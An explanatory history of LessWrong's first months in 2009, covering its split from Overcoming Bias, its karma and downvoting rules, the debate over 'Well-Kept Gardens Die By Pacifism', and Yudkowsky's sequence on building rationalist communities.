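# LessWrong's first months, February to June 2009

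## How LessWrong was set up and opened

LessWrong is a community website about human rationality, meaning how people form beliefs and make decisions, and how they could do both better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, opened it in late February 2009 as an offshoot of Overcoming Bias, a group blog on the same subject. The economist Robin Hanson had started that blog in November 2006. A notice from the week of its launch, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), names Hanson, Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Hal Finney and Peter McCluskey among the founders, and places the blog under Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Hanson and Yudkowsky came to write most of the posts.

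Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. "Singularity" meant the arrival of machine intelligence greater than human, and the institute's aim was what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, a machine of that kind whose goals would be good for people. He explained why he was writing about rationality instead in *...And Say No More Of It* (2009). For years he had tried to launch a movement directly around the Singularity, but it "just wasn't getting traction". Rationality was easier to discuss with strangers, since many of them already respected it. One of his "ulterior motives", he wrote, was to produce rationalists first and then try to recruit some of them. He added that if the problem of Friendly AI did not exist, he would probably be giving more or less his whole life to rationality anyway.

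According to the history on LessWrong's wiki, Yudkowsky tried around 2001 to teach people on a mailing list called SL4 to use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. He failed, went quiet to do research, made less progress than he had hoped, and turned to teaching the skills he thought the research needed. This account is second-hand and was written years later, but it fits what he wrote in 2009.

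### From one blog to two

By the autumn of 2008, both main writers of Overcoming Bias meant to post less. On 17 November, Yudkowsky asked readers what should happen next in *Whither OB?* (2008). The blog was then getting more than a quarter of a million page views a month. He described three options. In the first, seven good authors would each write one post a week. In the second, the blog would become a community site where anyone could post, readers voted, and editors moved the best posts to a front page. In the third, it would close before it got worse, with its archive left online. He preferred a hybrid, which would keep Overcoming Bias going with fewer posts of the same weight, advertise for new authors, and start a separate community site for shorter, more frequent posts.

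He based his argument for letting readers write on a single post, Kai Chang's "My Favorite Liar", about a professor who slipped one false statement into each lecture. It was the most popular piece the blog had ever run, and Chang was not one of the regular editors. He reasoned that if a tenth of the readers had one story that good, there would be an enormous number of posts. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had time to vet them, so readers would vote. One popular post was weak evidence of how many others could be written, and readers noticed this. Many replied that they would rather have one post a week from Hanson and Yudkowsky. Several said popular voting had led to groupthink, in-jokes and fifty threads on the same subject at Digg and Reddit, which ranked links by users' votes.

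The domain lesswrong.com was registered on 10 December 2008, according to the registration record in Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*. The name was still tentative seven weeks later. One reader objected that it implied the posts would be less wrong than average but still wrong, which seemed a poor way to attract authors.

Yudkowsky published the plan on 27 January 2009, in a status update on Overcoming Bias. Every new post would appear on LessWrong, where readers would vote it up or down. The chief editors would then "promote" the posts they approved of to Overcoming Bias, which would serve as LessWrong's front page. Because Google penalised duplicate text, a promoted post would have to move from LessWrong to Overcoming Bias, along with its comments. Yudkowsky had also reserved a last sequence, a series of posts meant to be read in order, on how to build rationalist communities.

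The strongest doubt in the comments was about who would write the posts. One reader pointed out that Overcoming Bias already accepted contributions, but hardly anyone besides Hanson and Yudkowsky sent any, and asked why new software would change that. The reader argued that regularly writing good posts took the commitment of a serious blogger, and that anyone that committed would start their own blog. Yudkowsky had no real answer, but said the editors might split Overcoming Bias off again if readers did not contribute good posts.

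### Reddit's code and the people behind the site

The new site ran on a modified copy of Reddit's software. Yudkowsky announced the choice in January without explaining it, so his reasons have to be inferred from his request in November. He had asked for "something Reddit-like" that would let users vote on posts, links and comments. He also wanted better threading, so that a reply would sit under the comment it answered, and a quick way for busy people to find what was new. A reader answered that Reddit had just opened its source code and that no site had a better comment system. Others proposed Scoop, the program behind the community blog Kuro5hin, or Slash, or a plain forum with good moderators. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute had both offered to pay if necessary, so price did not decide the matter. Reddit's code did most of what he had listed, and programmers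 could change the rest.

They had to change a fair amount of the Reddit code. Reddit was a site for sharing links, and LessWrong needed an editor for writing essays. The code also didn't allow comments from people without an account. Yudkowsky thought these comments were important for drawing in newcomers and hoped to restore them later.

Trike Apps, a software company also known as Tricycle, hosted and maintained the site. Yudkowsky collected complaints about it in the thread *Issues, Bugs, and Requested Features* (2009). The search box sent people to a test copy of the site on Trike's Australian address. Some authors waited for replies to articles that nobody else could see, because an unpublished draft looked just like a published post. Users whose karma (their running total of points from other people's votes) fell below zero saw scores such as 4,294,967,293. That number is 2³² − 3, which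 is how a 32-bit program displays −3 if it doesn't allow for negative numbers.

The Future of Humanity Institute lent its name and logo to LessWrong. The site's first About page had the words "brought to you by" the institute, with a disclaimer that neither the institute nor Oxford endorsed any particular view on the site. It is less clear how much money the institute contributed, if any, because the offer in November was conditional and Yudkowsky mentioned no sum.

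### The opening, and why its date varies

LessWrong opened in stages over about ten days. The times below are in Universal Time and come from the archive list at GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong.

"About Less Wrong" is dated 23 February. The first discussion thread, Yudkowsky's *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story* (2009), followed on 25 February, and the bug thread on 26 February. Yudkowsky invited Overcoming Bias readers to the site in *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story… at Less Wrong* (2009), posted at 4:06 on 27 February, when it was still the evening of the 26th in America. He told them that a beta version was live and that they could register and comment. Only administrators could post, he explained, because he wanted to see whether the site was stable and how voting and threading affected the tone of the comments.

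The thread was a good test because anyone could answer it. Yudkowsky had broken an awkward silence at a recent meetup by asking everyone what event had started them toward rationality, and now he asked all the site's readers. One commenter, at eleven, had refused to eat eggs out of respect for potential chickens while believing that human fetuses were only collections of cells. Noticing the inconsistency made the commenter suspect that "my brain is just telling me what it thinks I want to hear". Another got a book of scientific proofs of the Bible from a devout grandfather, spent what felt like hours afraid to open it, and resolved to want the truth no matter what. So many people simply named Overcoming Bias that Yudkowsky added a note asking for the particular insight and, if possible, the specific post. The thread now has 414 comments, but people kept adding to it for years, so the total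 doesn't show how much traffic it had in the first week.

Yudkowsky posted three more short prompts by 1 March, and then he and Hanson posted essays. On 5 March Yudkowsky announced on Overcoming Bias (2009) that any user with at least 20 karma, in effect 20 upvotes on their comments, could now post. An administrator could also "bless" someone with the right to post for a while. His list of existing posts included an essay by Steve Rayhawk and Anna Salamon on whether ideas, like diseases, grow more virulent where hygiene is poor. So at least two people besides the two main writers had a post on the site before the general opening.

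This explains why sources disagree about the launch date. LessWrong's wiki gives February 2009, while the entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives early March. The oldest page dates from 23 February, but nothing shows that the public could use the site that day. The site opened in late February if opening means that the public could register and comment, or on 5 March if it means that they could publish.

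The archive is even more misleading, because it includes posts from January 2009 and earlier that were not written for LessWrong. When the beta opened, Yudkowsky noted that no old posts had yet been imported. The site later imported his posts from Overcoming Bias with their original dates and comments, so even "Whither OB?" now appears on a website that did not exist when he wrote it. In the bug thread, users reported copying errors, including missing comments, a lost picture, stray Japanese characters and at least one post without its author's name. Votes are no guide either, because readers could keep voting on an imported post long after its listed date.

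### What became of the January plan

Overcoming Bias never became LessWrong's front page. In the beta announcement, Yudkowsky said that he, Hanson and "Nick" (presumably Bostrom) had revised some of the plans for the two sites, but he gave no reason. By 7 March, when the Internet Archive saved a copy of Overcoming Bias, the blog listed LessWrong as a "sister site". Each site showed the other's five latest posts in its sidebar, and Yudkowsky had told readers not to expect further regular summaries. LessWrong got its own front page, where promoted posts now appeared. Editors promoted posts for new content, clear argument, good writing, popularity and importance, to provide a filtered stream for people without time to read everything.

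The outcome was closer to the November hybrid than to the January scheme. It also removed a practical difficulty, since posts no longer had to disappear from one site to appear on the other, though whether this influenced the three editors is unknown. Overcoming Bias then became Hanson's personal blog, but not in a single step in February 2009, as the wiki implies. The first post on the saved page of 7 March is by someone who refers to "Robin" in the third person.

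### The ban on the Singularity

On 9 February, before the site existed, Yudkowsky wrote in *...And Say No More Of It* that LessWrong would start with "a two-month moratorium" on Friendly AI and other topics related to the Singularity or an intelligence explosion. He had requested the ban himself.

Part of the reason was balance. Yudkowsky and Hanson had spent November and December 2008 arguing on Overcoming Bias about how suddenly a machine might improve itself. Their exchange fills a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky now apologised to readers who had no interest in the subject for having "polluted your blog". He also feared that a forum meant for a general audience would narrow its focus and disappear.

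The reason Yudkowsky discussed at greatest length was that a larger goal could make people less motivated to work on the smaller goals that served it. He thought that someone handing out flyers for rationality would become less keen if they also believed the flyers might help a Friendly AI project, even though this gave them one more reason to hand them out. Every preliminary looked dull next to building the AI, and outsiders could not join in the research itself. Rationality offered plenty for volunteers to do, and he did not want the "mysterious slowness" of organising around the Singularity to spread to it. His only evidence was his own years of trying. His explanation of why one particular movement had stalled is plausible, but a dull message or a small audience would also have stalled it.

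Yudkowsky had claimed that an ulterior motive works only for someone who pursues the overt purpose faithfully, for its own sake. A commenter called Nominull objected that nobody can maximise two things at once, so any move made for the ulterior motive must serve the overt purpose less well. Yudkowsky replied that Nominull should imagine agents who are imperfect reasoners, and ask when aiming straight at a goal fails to reach it. Another reader, who had come for the AI posts two months earlier, begged for them back.

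LessWrong's *Topic That Must Not Be Named*, a wiki entry written after the event, records that the rule covered the Singularity and artificial general intelligence (a machine able to do the full range of human mental work). The rule ran until the end of April 2009, two months from the beta, as promised. In earlier revisions of the entry, Yudkowsky only "mentioned" topics that deserved a moratorium, but the topics and end date are the same throughout. Users called them the topics that must not be named, and the Singularity Institute became the institute that must not be named. In the *Off Topic Discussion Thread April 2009* (2009), where the challenge was to be as far off topic as possible, one commenter listed "Singularity; Artificial General Intelligence; Coherent Extrapolated Volition!" and asked, "Do I win yet?" The third item was Yudkowsky's own proposal for what a Friendly AI should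 aim at.

After the two months of silence, he wanted Friendly AI to be one cause among several on LessWrong. Members of each cause would come for company and practice, and could be downvoted if they steered every conversation toward it. A later commenter on the same post wondered why no other cause had appeared on the site when the invitation had been repeated so often.

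## How voting, karma and moderation worked

Apart from a temporary ban on discussing the Singularity, LessWrong opened with few written rules about what belonged there and relied on votes instead. Any registered user could vote a post or comment up or down by one point. Each vote also changed the author's karma by one point, and users needed 20 karma to publish posts. The site hid comments that fell below −4 unless a reader clicked to open them or changed the setting.

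The 2009 rules in this table come from comments that users and developers wrote at the time. Some numbers on LessWrong's surviving About page are different because the administrators kept editing it for years.

| Rule | March 2009 | Late April 2009 | Later About page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score of a comment | 1 | 0 | Not given |
| Karma needed to publish a post | 20 | 20 | 20, or 2 in the discussion area |
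| Comments hidden by default | Below −4 | Below −4 | −3 or lower |
| Limit on a user's downvotes | None | Four times their karma | Four times their karma |
| Value of a vote on a post | 1 point | 1 point | 10 points, or 1 in the discussion area |

### The author's own vote

Comments started at 1 point because the software automatically counted a vote from the author. That point also went into the author's karma, so twenty comments that nobody else voted on earned 20 points. This should have been enough to publish posts, since the right to post depended only on total karma, though nobody in the threads reported qualifying that way. A user in *Issues, Bugs, and Requested Features* noticed that authors kept the karma from comments they deleted, so someone could gain points even faster by posting spam, deleting it a second later, and repeating.

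Some users defended the automatic vote. One argued that people post a comment only if they think it is worth reading, so 1 was an accurate starting score, and a score of 0 showed that one person had liked the comment and one had not. This user also thought a free point was useful in a young community because it rewarded commenting over silence, but was willing to give up the karma if the displayed score still started at 1.

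Yudkowsky wanted comment scores to start at 0 because he thought people were too reluctant to downvote. He complained that people treated a score of 0 as "insult enough", −1 as terrible and −4 as "hardly imaginable", so bad comments stayed where newcomers would see them. He hoped that starting at 0 would make −1 seem less awful and lead people to use it more.

He announced the change on 8 April in *Zero-based karma coming through* (2009). From that evening, new posts and comments would start at 0 and nobody could vote on their own. A user called dfranke tested this by posting a comment, and got no karma for it.

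Old totals stayed as they were. Yudkowsky said revising them would apparently be too complicated. dfranke thought two database commands would be enough, one to take a point off every old comment and one to take a point off each user's karma for every comment they had written. Yudkowsky replied that some people had deliberately removed their own votes to test the system, and that Reddit's software did not store its data in the usual way. wmoore, a developer, explained that the program kept each user's karma total separately from the votes, with another copy in a memory cache, so changing the database directly was unsafe. A correction written in Python would be "relatively straightforward", but wmoore doubted it was worth the trouble, because the site had no truly obnoxious users to deal with. One user was disappointed, since a few people with poor comments had high karma just from commenting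 so often. Another suggested treating the extra points as a bonus for early adopters.

The worry came up again after LessWrong moved to new software. In *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), the site's team noted that people could "grind karma" just by being active, which they thought was good for motivation but worrying if karma also decided who could be trusted with moderation.

### What votes were supposed to mean

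Shortly before the April change, a user called gjm started a thread to see if people could agree on how to vote. gjm saw votes as the nearest thing the site had to a consensus, and thought they helped readers find what was worth reading and writers adjust to their audience. Karma, in gjm's view, was meant to motivate people to take part and do it well, and to show which writers were worth reading.

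gjm thought comment scores matched quality reasonably well, but that karma rewarded writing a lot at least as much as writing well. This is because karma was a sum. Someone who wrote 200 comments with an average score of half a point would have 100 karma, while someone who wrote 20 comments averaging four points would have 80. Removing the author's vote made this less severe but didn't fix it. Several people suggested showing an average as well.

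gjm also suggested letting voters attach a short anonymous explanation, which would appear when a reader hovered over the score. Many people wanted to know why they had lost points. Scott Alexander, who wrote on LessWrong as Yvain, had already objected to any duty to explain. He was not prepared to write an essay on what was wrong with a comment if its author hadn't taken three seconds to write a decent one.

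A user named CannibalSmith offered a simpler rule: upvote what you want to see at the top of the page, and downvote anything else. Yudkowsky added that people should vote a comment below −4 if they didn't want others to see it without clicking. These rules conflict, though each sounds sensible. Suppose 40 people vote on whether a comment belongs at the top, and 12 say yes. The other 28 vote it down, so its score is 12 − 28 = −16 and the site hides it, even though all 28 may have thought it was good enough for the middle of the page. The site would hide the comment even if 17 people wanted it at the top, since 17 − 23 = −6. As more people voted, the share of upvotes a comment needed to stay visible rose toward half.

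In practice, most people didn't vote this way. One user removed the automatic vote from weaker comments, watched their scores, and concluded that people often voted to correct a score. Someone might upvote a comment at −1 because they thought it didn't deserve to be negative, but not vote on the same comment at 0. Another user called this a "soft" vote, which pushes a score towards neutral but not past it. The software had no way to distinguish soft votes from "hard" votes, which push a score as far as possible in one direction.

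Soft voting made scores less informative. MrHen, a newcomer with a little over 50 karma, complained that everything seemed to drift towards 0 unless it was outstanding. MrHen's own comments ranged from about −2 to 5. When MrHen asked why a comment had lost points, its score tended to go back up, which made it even harder to tell whether the comment had been bad.

Another problem was that people downvoted comments because they disagreed with them. Early on, a user in the bug thread asked for two separate votes, one for quality and one for agreement. Well-argued but unpopular comments could then rise to the top, and readers who liked a comment's conclusion might notice that many others found its argument poor. Yudkowsky called the suggestion "brilliant", but said the programmers had more urgent work. LessWrong added agreement votes to all new comment threads in June 2022.

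Voters may have struggled to separate how important a comment was from whether they agreed with it. A respondent to *Essay-Question Poll* described opening the comments to make an objection and finding that somebody had already made it. The respondent would upvote that comment as an important contribution, but nearly always agreed with it too.

### The anti-kibitzer

In *LessWrong antikibitzer* (2009), Marcello Herreshoff released a small Firefox script that hid authors' names and scores, with a button to show them again. He was worried about information cascades, in which people copy earlier votes instead of judging for themselves, and about well-known users getting too many upvotes. The script's name comes from "kibitzer", an onlooker who comments on other people's games.

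Using it, he soon found that several comments he thought Yudkowsky had written were by other people, and that some good arguments came from users he had been too quick to dismiss as trolls. One commenter suggested that votes cast with names visible should count for only half a point. Another commenter proposed describing this as a bonus for voting blind, which would use one bias to correct another.

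Other users thought names were useful. One knew an author who made very good points but sometimes skipped over serious difficulties, and wanted to know when to read more critically. Another said that respect for the person who holds an opinion often leads people to consider it when they would otherwise dismiss it. Hiding names also made conversations hard to follow, and one user nearly replied to their own old comment. Developers later added the tool to the site's preferences. About ten years later, Herreshoff rewrote it in *LessWrong v2.0 Anti-Kibitzer*, replacing each name with a coloured bar so that readers could still tell the speakers apart.

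Nobody seems to have measured whether the tool changed how people voted, although one user asked for a version that would record votes with and without it. The closest study was Gwern Branwen's *LW anchoring experiment*, which tested whether a mindless positive or negative first comment changed an article's score. Branwen found a medium-to-large effect, but the data didn't meet the assumptions of the statistical test, so there may have been no effect.

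### "Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism"

Yudkowsky made his full case for downvoting on 21 April, in *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* (2009), part of the sequence on rationalist communities he had promised in January. He argued that good online communities die mainly because they refuse to defend themselves.

In his account of the decline, a fool joins a good discussion and makes it slightly worse. An articulate fool does more damage, because people feel obliged to reply and the fool then dominates the conversation. The site becomes less fun and attracts fewer good newcomers. When a second fool arrives, the two begin talking to each other, and some of the old members leave. Those with the highest standards and the best opportunities elsewhere leave first, so each departure lowers the quality further.

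Yudkowsky gave two reasons why communities let this happen. Many of their members learned to hate censorship at universities, where fees, grades and social rules keep disruptive people out. He compared them to pacifists in a country whose soldiers already guard its borders. He also suspected that an egalitarian instinct against letting anyone become a chief makes ordinary moderation look like a grab for power. He thought people accused moderators of abuse much more often than moderators committed it, and that members who disliked a moderator could leave. Because anyone can leave, he argued, a site has to stay enjoyable, and moderators who wait until they are certain someone is harmful act too late.

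Eliezer Yudkowsky had watched communities die because, he thought, they trusted their moderators too little. LessWrong had karma, so he said its readers had to trust themselves. If they wanted to downvote a comment but worried that they merely disagreed with it, he bet that the comment was bad at least nine times out of ten. He ended, "You have the downvote. Use it or USENET", referring to the old network of discussion groups that he thought newcomers had ruined.

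His evidence was his own experience. He named no community that had died this way, and his figure of nine in ten was a guess. The mechanism is plausible, but a community's best members also leave when they lose interest or when a moderator drives them out, and these departures can look alike to an outsider.

### Objections in the comments

Several commenters had seen moderators destroy communities. One described a reasonable forum where the moderators stretched the definition of "troll" to suit their mood, until they banned a respected member who occasionally mentioned being transsexual. Another thought moderation had to be visible and consistent, with a way to appeal and named moderators who followed their own rules.

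A more difficult objection was that the supposed fools might be right. An economist described defending free markets on forums where most people rejected them, and where anyone who persisted could be accused of ruining the place. Another user, who had seen this perhaps once in 20 years online, asked for examples. Someone replied by alluding to the poker players' saying that if you can't spot the sucker at the table, it's you. Members of a closed-minded community would not notice that they were driving out people who were right, so their failure to remember any cases is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Yudkowsky's nine-in-ten figure has the same weakness, since the people judging whether the comment was bad are the ones who wanted to downvote it.

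In the thread, a new user called byrnema, who had some sympathy with religion, assumed that she was one of the fools Yudkowsky meant. She apologised and prepared to leave. Others told her that her comments were generally good and that Yudkowsky would have warned anyone he was thinking of banning. One of them complained that when leaders criticise unnamed people for vague offences, readers can't tell whether they are guilty. Anna Salamon wanted a thread where beginners could ask basic questions. Only 20 of the 234 people who had completed her recent survey were aged twenty or under.

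In a thread that had begun with a call to remove low-quality comments, another user, ciphergoth, proposed calling LessWrong an atheists-only community, arguing that anyone who didn't understand why theism was ruled out wasn't ready to post. Someone asked if this would keep out Robert Aumann, a religious game theorist whose mathematical work on rationality LessWrong users admired. "Um. No. Busted", ciphergoth answered, and later settled for calling it an atheist community that religious people could join. Most who replied preferred to judge people by their comments.

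In 2017 a commenter called the essay "wrong in retrospect" because LessWrong had become less lively, which the commenter blamed on groupthink, possibly made worse by karma, and on too much moderation. This is one person's explanation, and the decline could have had many causes. In 2018 a forum moderator who had relied on the essay for nearly ten years decided that it had an unstated assumption, that people who leave a badly run online community have others to go to. By then a few large companies controlled most of these communities.

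### A limit on downvotes, and the "boo" button

At almost the same time as Yudkowsky asked people to downvote more, the developers limited users to as many downvotes as they had karma. According to wmoore, the aim was to stop someone from registering an account and voting down everything on the site.

The limit immediately affected thomblake, one of the site's most active voters, who tried to read every comment and downvoted more than a third of them. The developers counted 2,538 downvotes from thomblake, equal to about 21 per cent of all the comments and articles on the site. They had assumed that few people would come near the limit, and quickly raised it to four times a user's karma, which still left thomblake about 500 votes over.

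Under the new rule, anyone who upvoted thomblake's comments also gave him four more downvotes, so people had a reason to upvote users whose judgement they trusted, whatever the quality of the comment. Readers who never commented could no longer downvote at all. Because upvotes had no limit, an attacker could still create several accounts and have them vote for each other. The problem was at least partly real, though thomblake asked, "Are we just chasing ghosts?" Some users had already lost about 20 points in half an hour, apparently because someone was going through their old comments, and in July 2014 the moderators banned a user called Eugine_Nier for mass downvoting. A limit that rises with karma does little to stop established members from doing this.

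Others thought a full downvote was too harsh for a comment that was merely dull. On 22 April a user released another Firefox script that added a "Vote boo" button. Each press had a 30 per cent chance of casting a real downvote, so it took an average of 0.3 points from the comment's author. The idea was that people should lose a little karma for mediocre comments and could make up the loss with good ones.

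Critics asked why a comment that kept a discussion going should lose karma. One user had already given up on posting a comment because of the new enthusiasm for downvoting. Some thought this was a good result, since one person writes a comment and dozens read it. Another user wanted to judge comments that started a discussion more strictly than replies. Users also disagreed about short expressions of thanks or sympathy. Some wanted these to stay at 0, as a normal part of conversation, while others wanted to discourage them because they filled the screen.

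People were still reluctant to downvote in 2018, when the site's team estimated that they were two or three times as hesitant to downvote as to upvote. The team considered making each downvote count double or triple against a user's karma.

### The essay in later disputes

By 2025 the essay had become a standard defence of strong moderation on LessWrong. That July, Oliver Habryka, the head moderator, quoted a long passage from it while arguing with two long-standing users. He said that a site like LessWrong needed someone with taste who trusted their own judgement. He added that the people most involved in running the site broadly agreed that too little moderation was a bigger danger than too much. He agreed with Yudkowsky that people should downvote more, but thought votes alone were clearly not enough.

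One of the two users, who had been around since the Overcoming Bias days, objected with the same garden metaphor, writing that LessWrong was "my well-kept garden, too" and "I am not a 'weed.'" The user feared that people would stop giving honest negative opinions if moderators could punish anything that looked like social pressure. Habryka replied that some commenters had silenced more people than any moderation policy ever would, by being persistent and unpleasant.

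The other user, Said Achmiz, claimed that the moderators had caused the worst disruptions themselves. He said a simple question had grown into more than a hundred comments about site norms only because Habryka stepped in. Habryka replied that he had only cast a weak downvote and explained it when asked. He told Achmiz that a ban was likely within days.

In a related argument, one user said it was pointless for Habryka to describe a standard as his own, because an administrator's standards are the ones that count. Another replied that everyone knew who had the power, and that the disagreement was about what the rules should be. Yudkowsky's essay is little help with that question, since he says members who distrust a moderator should leave. Leaving was a much bigger loss for people who had spent fifteen years on the site and saw it as the main place to discuss rationality than it would have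 been in April 2009, when LessWrong was two months old.

Users were still linking to the essay in 2026. One did in May, in a post asking for a discussion of LessWrong's policy on calls for violence, and another in July, in a post about leaving the EA Forum.

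## Yudkowsky's closing sequence and the dispute over it

"Well-Kept Gardens" came near the end of "The Craft and the Community", a sequence Yudkowsky wrote in March and April 2009 about how people could build groups that got better at rationality. LessWrong Wiki's *The Craft and the Community* lists 31 posts, the last of his two years of daily writing. In his guide to the sequence, also called *The Craft and the Community* (2009), he described it as a list of tasks and warnings for whoever tried to build such groups later, not a complete recipe. He had started writing about the main difficulty, how to teach rationality at all, in the first week of March.

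### Teaching and self-deception

In "Unteachable Excellence", posted on 2 March, Yudkowsky attacked books that promise to make the reader the next Warren Buffett. He argued that Buffett's company spends a great deal of time searching for excellent managers because nobody knows how to turn bright children into chief executives. People can teach methods such as testing ideas by experiment and reinvesting profits, but these no longer seem impressive because so many people use them. He also thought that lessons about failure carried over better from one field to another. Buffett and Einstein succeeded in very different ways, but "how not to be an idiot" is similar in most professions.

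A commenter pointed out that failures are harder to study than this suggests. Many more people took the same risks as the subjects of get-rich biographies and lost their houses, but nobody wrote their stories. A reader would need both kinds of story to learn what Buffett did differently. The next day, in *Teaching the Unteachable*, Yudkowsky turned to skills that are hard to pass on because the people who have them can't explain them.

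On 4 March, in *No, Really, I've Deceived Myself*, Yudkowsky described a conversation with an intelligent woman who was nominally an Orthodox Jew. She told him that she had been an atheist in high school, had decided to act as if she believed in God, and had gradually come to believe. He concluded that she did not actually believe in God. Over several hours she kept saying "I believe in God" and never "There is a God", and she talked about how her belief helped her rather than how God did. He thought she only believed that she had deceived herself, and that this led her to expect the benefits of faith, much as with a placebo. In a follow-up, *Belief in Self-Deception*, he added that she was honestly unaware that her attempt to deceive herself had failed.

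He was relying on one person's choice of words, and someone defending her faith to a sceptic might talk about belief for other reasons. But if he was right, people can be mistaken about what they believe, and asking students isn't enough for a teacher to find out whether a course has made them more rational.

### Why a school of rationality would need tests

Yudkowsky began the sequence itself with *Raising the Sanity Waterline*. He compared religion to a dead canary in a coal mine, because removing the canary would not remove the gas. He then imagined a course that never mentioned religion, even indirectly, but taught subjects such as what counts as evidence and how to tell a real explanation from a fake one. In this scenario, a survey five years later would compare how many of the students and how many of a control group had lost their religion.

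This was a thought experiment, and Yudkowsky had no results to report. He thought religious Nobel laureates, including Robert Aumann, showed how low the general standard was, since a basic undergraduate course should have been enough to correct them. But Aumann worked on rationality himself, so his faith could just as well suggest that people who know the rules of evidence don't apply them to everything.

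People often told Yudkowsky that they had known a couple of rational people who didn't seem any happier. In *A Sense That More Is Possible*, he answered that these people were not very rational. He believed thinking could be a skill that people practised as hard as grandmasters practise chess, and that even the psychologists he most admired probably knew less about thinking than the mathematician John Conway knew about mathematics. He included himself in this, since he had worked out one part of the art, how to clear up confused ideas, and had no room in his life for a second.

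Yudkowsky gave three reasons why no such training existed: few people had the ambition, the results were hard to check, and "rationalists" had trouble working in groups. In the usual study of how to reduce a bias, students practised for an hour and were tested two weeks later. He wanted half the volunteers to take one version of a three-month course and half to take another, with a survey of everyone after five years.

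Yudkowsky used an essay by Gillian Russell in *Epistemic Viciousness* to describe what happens to schools that can't check their results. When Russell was eleven, her martial arts teacher told the class that after three years of punching the air they would be able to kill a bull with one blow, and she believed him. Martial artists suffer from what she called data poverty. Nobody can practise breaking necks, so nobody knows which technique works or, as a result, which way of training is better. Russell acknowledged that some respectable sciences are short of data too, but she complained that martial artists went on trusting their teachers as if they had plenty of it.

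Yudkowsky added that martial arts had declined after masters stopped fighting in earnest. He had remembered this as one of Russell's points, but found on rereading that it wasn't in her essay.

Commenters replied that martial arts had since found a test in mixed tournaments, which had shown that some styles were far better than others, and that fighters soon combined the methods that worked. One user objected that the rules excluded the most dangerous techniques, so a style built on them could lose without being bad. Another asked how anyone would find out if this was false, and the first user later admitted to repeating an untested theory. Other users argued more narrowly that a tournament fighter faces one opponent, with a referee and no knives, so winning shows less about self-defence than it seems to. Any test of rationality would probably have the same weakness, because students would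 get better at whatever it measured.

Yvain suggested ways to keep students from trusting a teacher too much. The teacher could plant errors, as the professor in "My Favorite Liar" did. Students could report anonymously that they hadn't understood, and a student who wanted to question the teacher could wear a special hat that gave complete immunity from criticism. Another commenter disliked the martial arts comparison because it suited someone who wanted to be a guru, which Yudkowsky said he didn't want to be.

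He thought psychotherapy had already gone wrong in this way. According to his guide, when nobody can test results, people gain prestige by founding a new school and attracting students. A LessWrong wiki page, *Rationality Verification*, adds that experiments had found no discernible difference in how well schools of therapy worked.

### Three levels of verification

Hanson had asked on 1 March, in "Test Your Rationality", how people could test their own rationality. Two weeks later, in "Three Levels of Rationality Verification", Yudkowsky sorted possible tests by their uses.

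Reputational tests show whether a teacher's standing is based on anything real. A martial arts master who fights masters from other schools, and doesn't lose too often, is at least not a fraud. But each master fights with everything he knows, so the result doesn't show which part of his training helped.

To find that out, a school needs an experimental test, which randomly assigns a hundred students to one method and a hundred to another and compares the results. Yudkowsky's example was happiness research, which grew quickly after psychologists found that people's ratings of how good they felt, on a scale of 1 to 10, agreed well with other measures. Such ratings can be quite inaccurate for each person and still be useful. If random error typically moves one answer by 2 points, it moves the average of 100 answers by only 0.2, because averaging divides the typical error by the square root of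 the number of people.

The same question would be useless to an employer who wanted to hire the happiest applicant. An error of 2 points matters when judging one person, and anyone who wanted the job could answer 10. For this purpose Yudkowsky wanted organizational tests, which are accurate for individuals and hard to cheat. Most of his examples were failures. Students can study for the SAT, the American college entrance test, without getting better at anything else. Colleges that both teach and grant degrees have a reason not to fail people. A hedge fund can report returns of 20 per cent by selling puts, a kind of insurance that earns the seller money until prices fall. He noted that universities still manage to train engineers, so a test may not need to be perfect.

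Yudkowsky had no test of rationality for any of these levels. He asked readers to think of tests before looking at each other's ideas, and the thread grew to 247 comments. In April he proposed in "Mandatory Secret Identities" that students should at some point leave the dojo, or training hall, and try their skills in the outside world, instead of hoping mainly to open their own dojo. He acknowledges in his guide that readers did not like the post.

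### Why nonconformists cooperate badly

Even a tested method would need people to organise the training, and Yudkowsky thought the atheists, programmers, libertarians and science fiction fans he hoped to recruit were bad at joint projects. In *Why Our Kind Can’t Cooperate* he compared two appeals for money. At his childhood synagogue, the rabbi and treasurer explained the expenses, and members called out their pledges from their seats. Years later, he sent several mailing lists an appeal for a nonprofit. He didn't name it in the post because of the topic ban, but the later book version shows that it was the Singularity Institute.

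People immediately wrote to the lists to explain why they weren't donating. Others did donate, including someone who sent $111.11 with an enthusiastic note, but none of them said so on the lists. Each donor therefore saw a series of objections and might have thought nobody else had given. Yudkowsky blamed a habit of voicing disagreement and keeping agreement private. He asked readers to imagine a conference where one person after another came to the microphone, said the talk was brilliant, and sat down. He thought most of them would find this disturbing but would find a queue of objectors normal. He also thought they were ashamed of showing strong feelings about a cause.

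The story illustrates the problem well, but it doesn't show how much the silence reduced donations. Synagogue members already belonged to a group, met in person and knew what their money paid for. Yudkowsky's readers may have given less because they lacked these advantages, or because they doubted the institute's mission. He was more careful about his comparison with the Raelians, a flying-saucer religion with about 40,000 members. He noted that there might be a hundred failed saucer cults for every famous one, so copying the Raelians would be a poor plan.

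In *Your Price for Joining* he explained the same failure with the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Most people refuse offers of less than 20 per cent. In Indonesia, where the average income was then $670 a year, some players turned down $30 out of $100, about two weeks' wages.

A refusal like this may be sensible between two people, but it doesn't work in a large group. Suppose 50 people share $100 and each insists on at least 20 per cent. Together they demand $1,000, but an equal share is only $2, a tenth of what each demands. In a joint project people demand influence instead of money, such as a change of strategy or a different font on the website. Yudkowsky suspected that human instincts about joining came from bands of around 40 hunter-gatherers who all knew each other, where one person could reasonably expect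 to change the plan.

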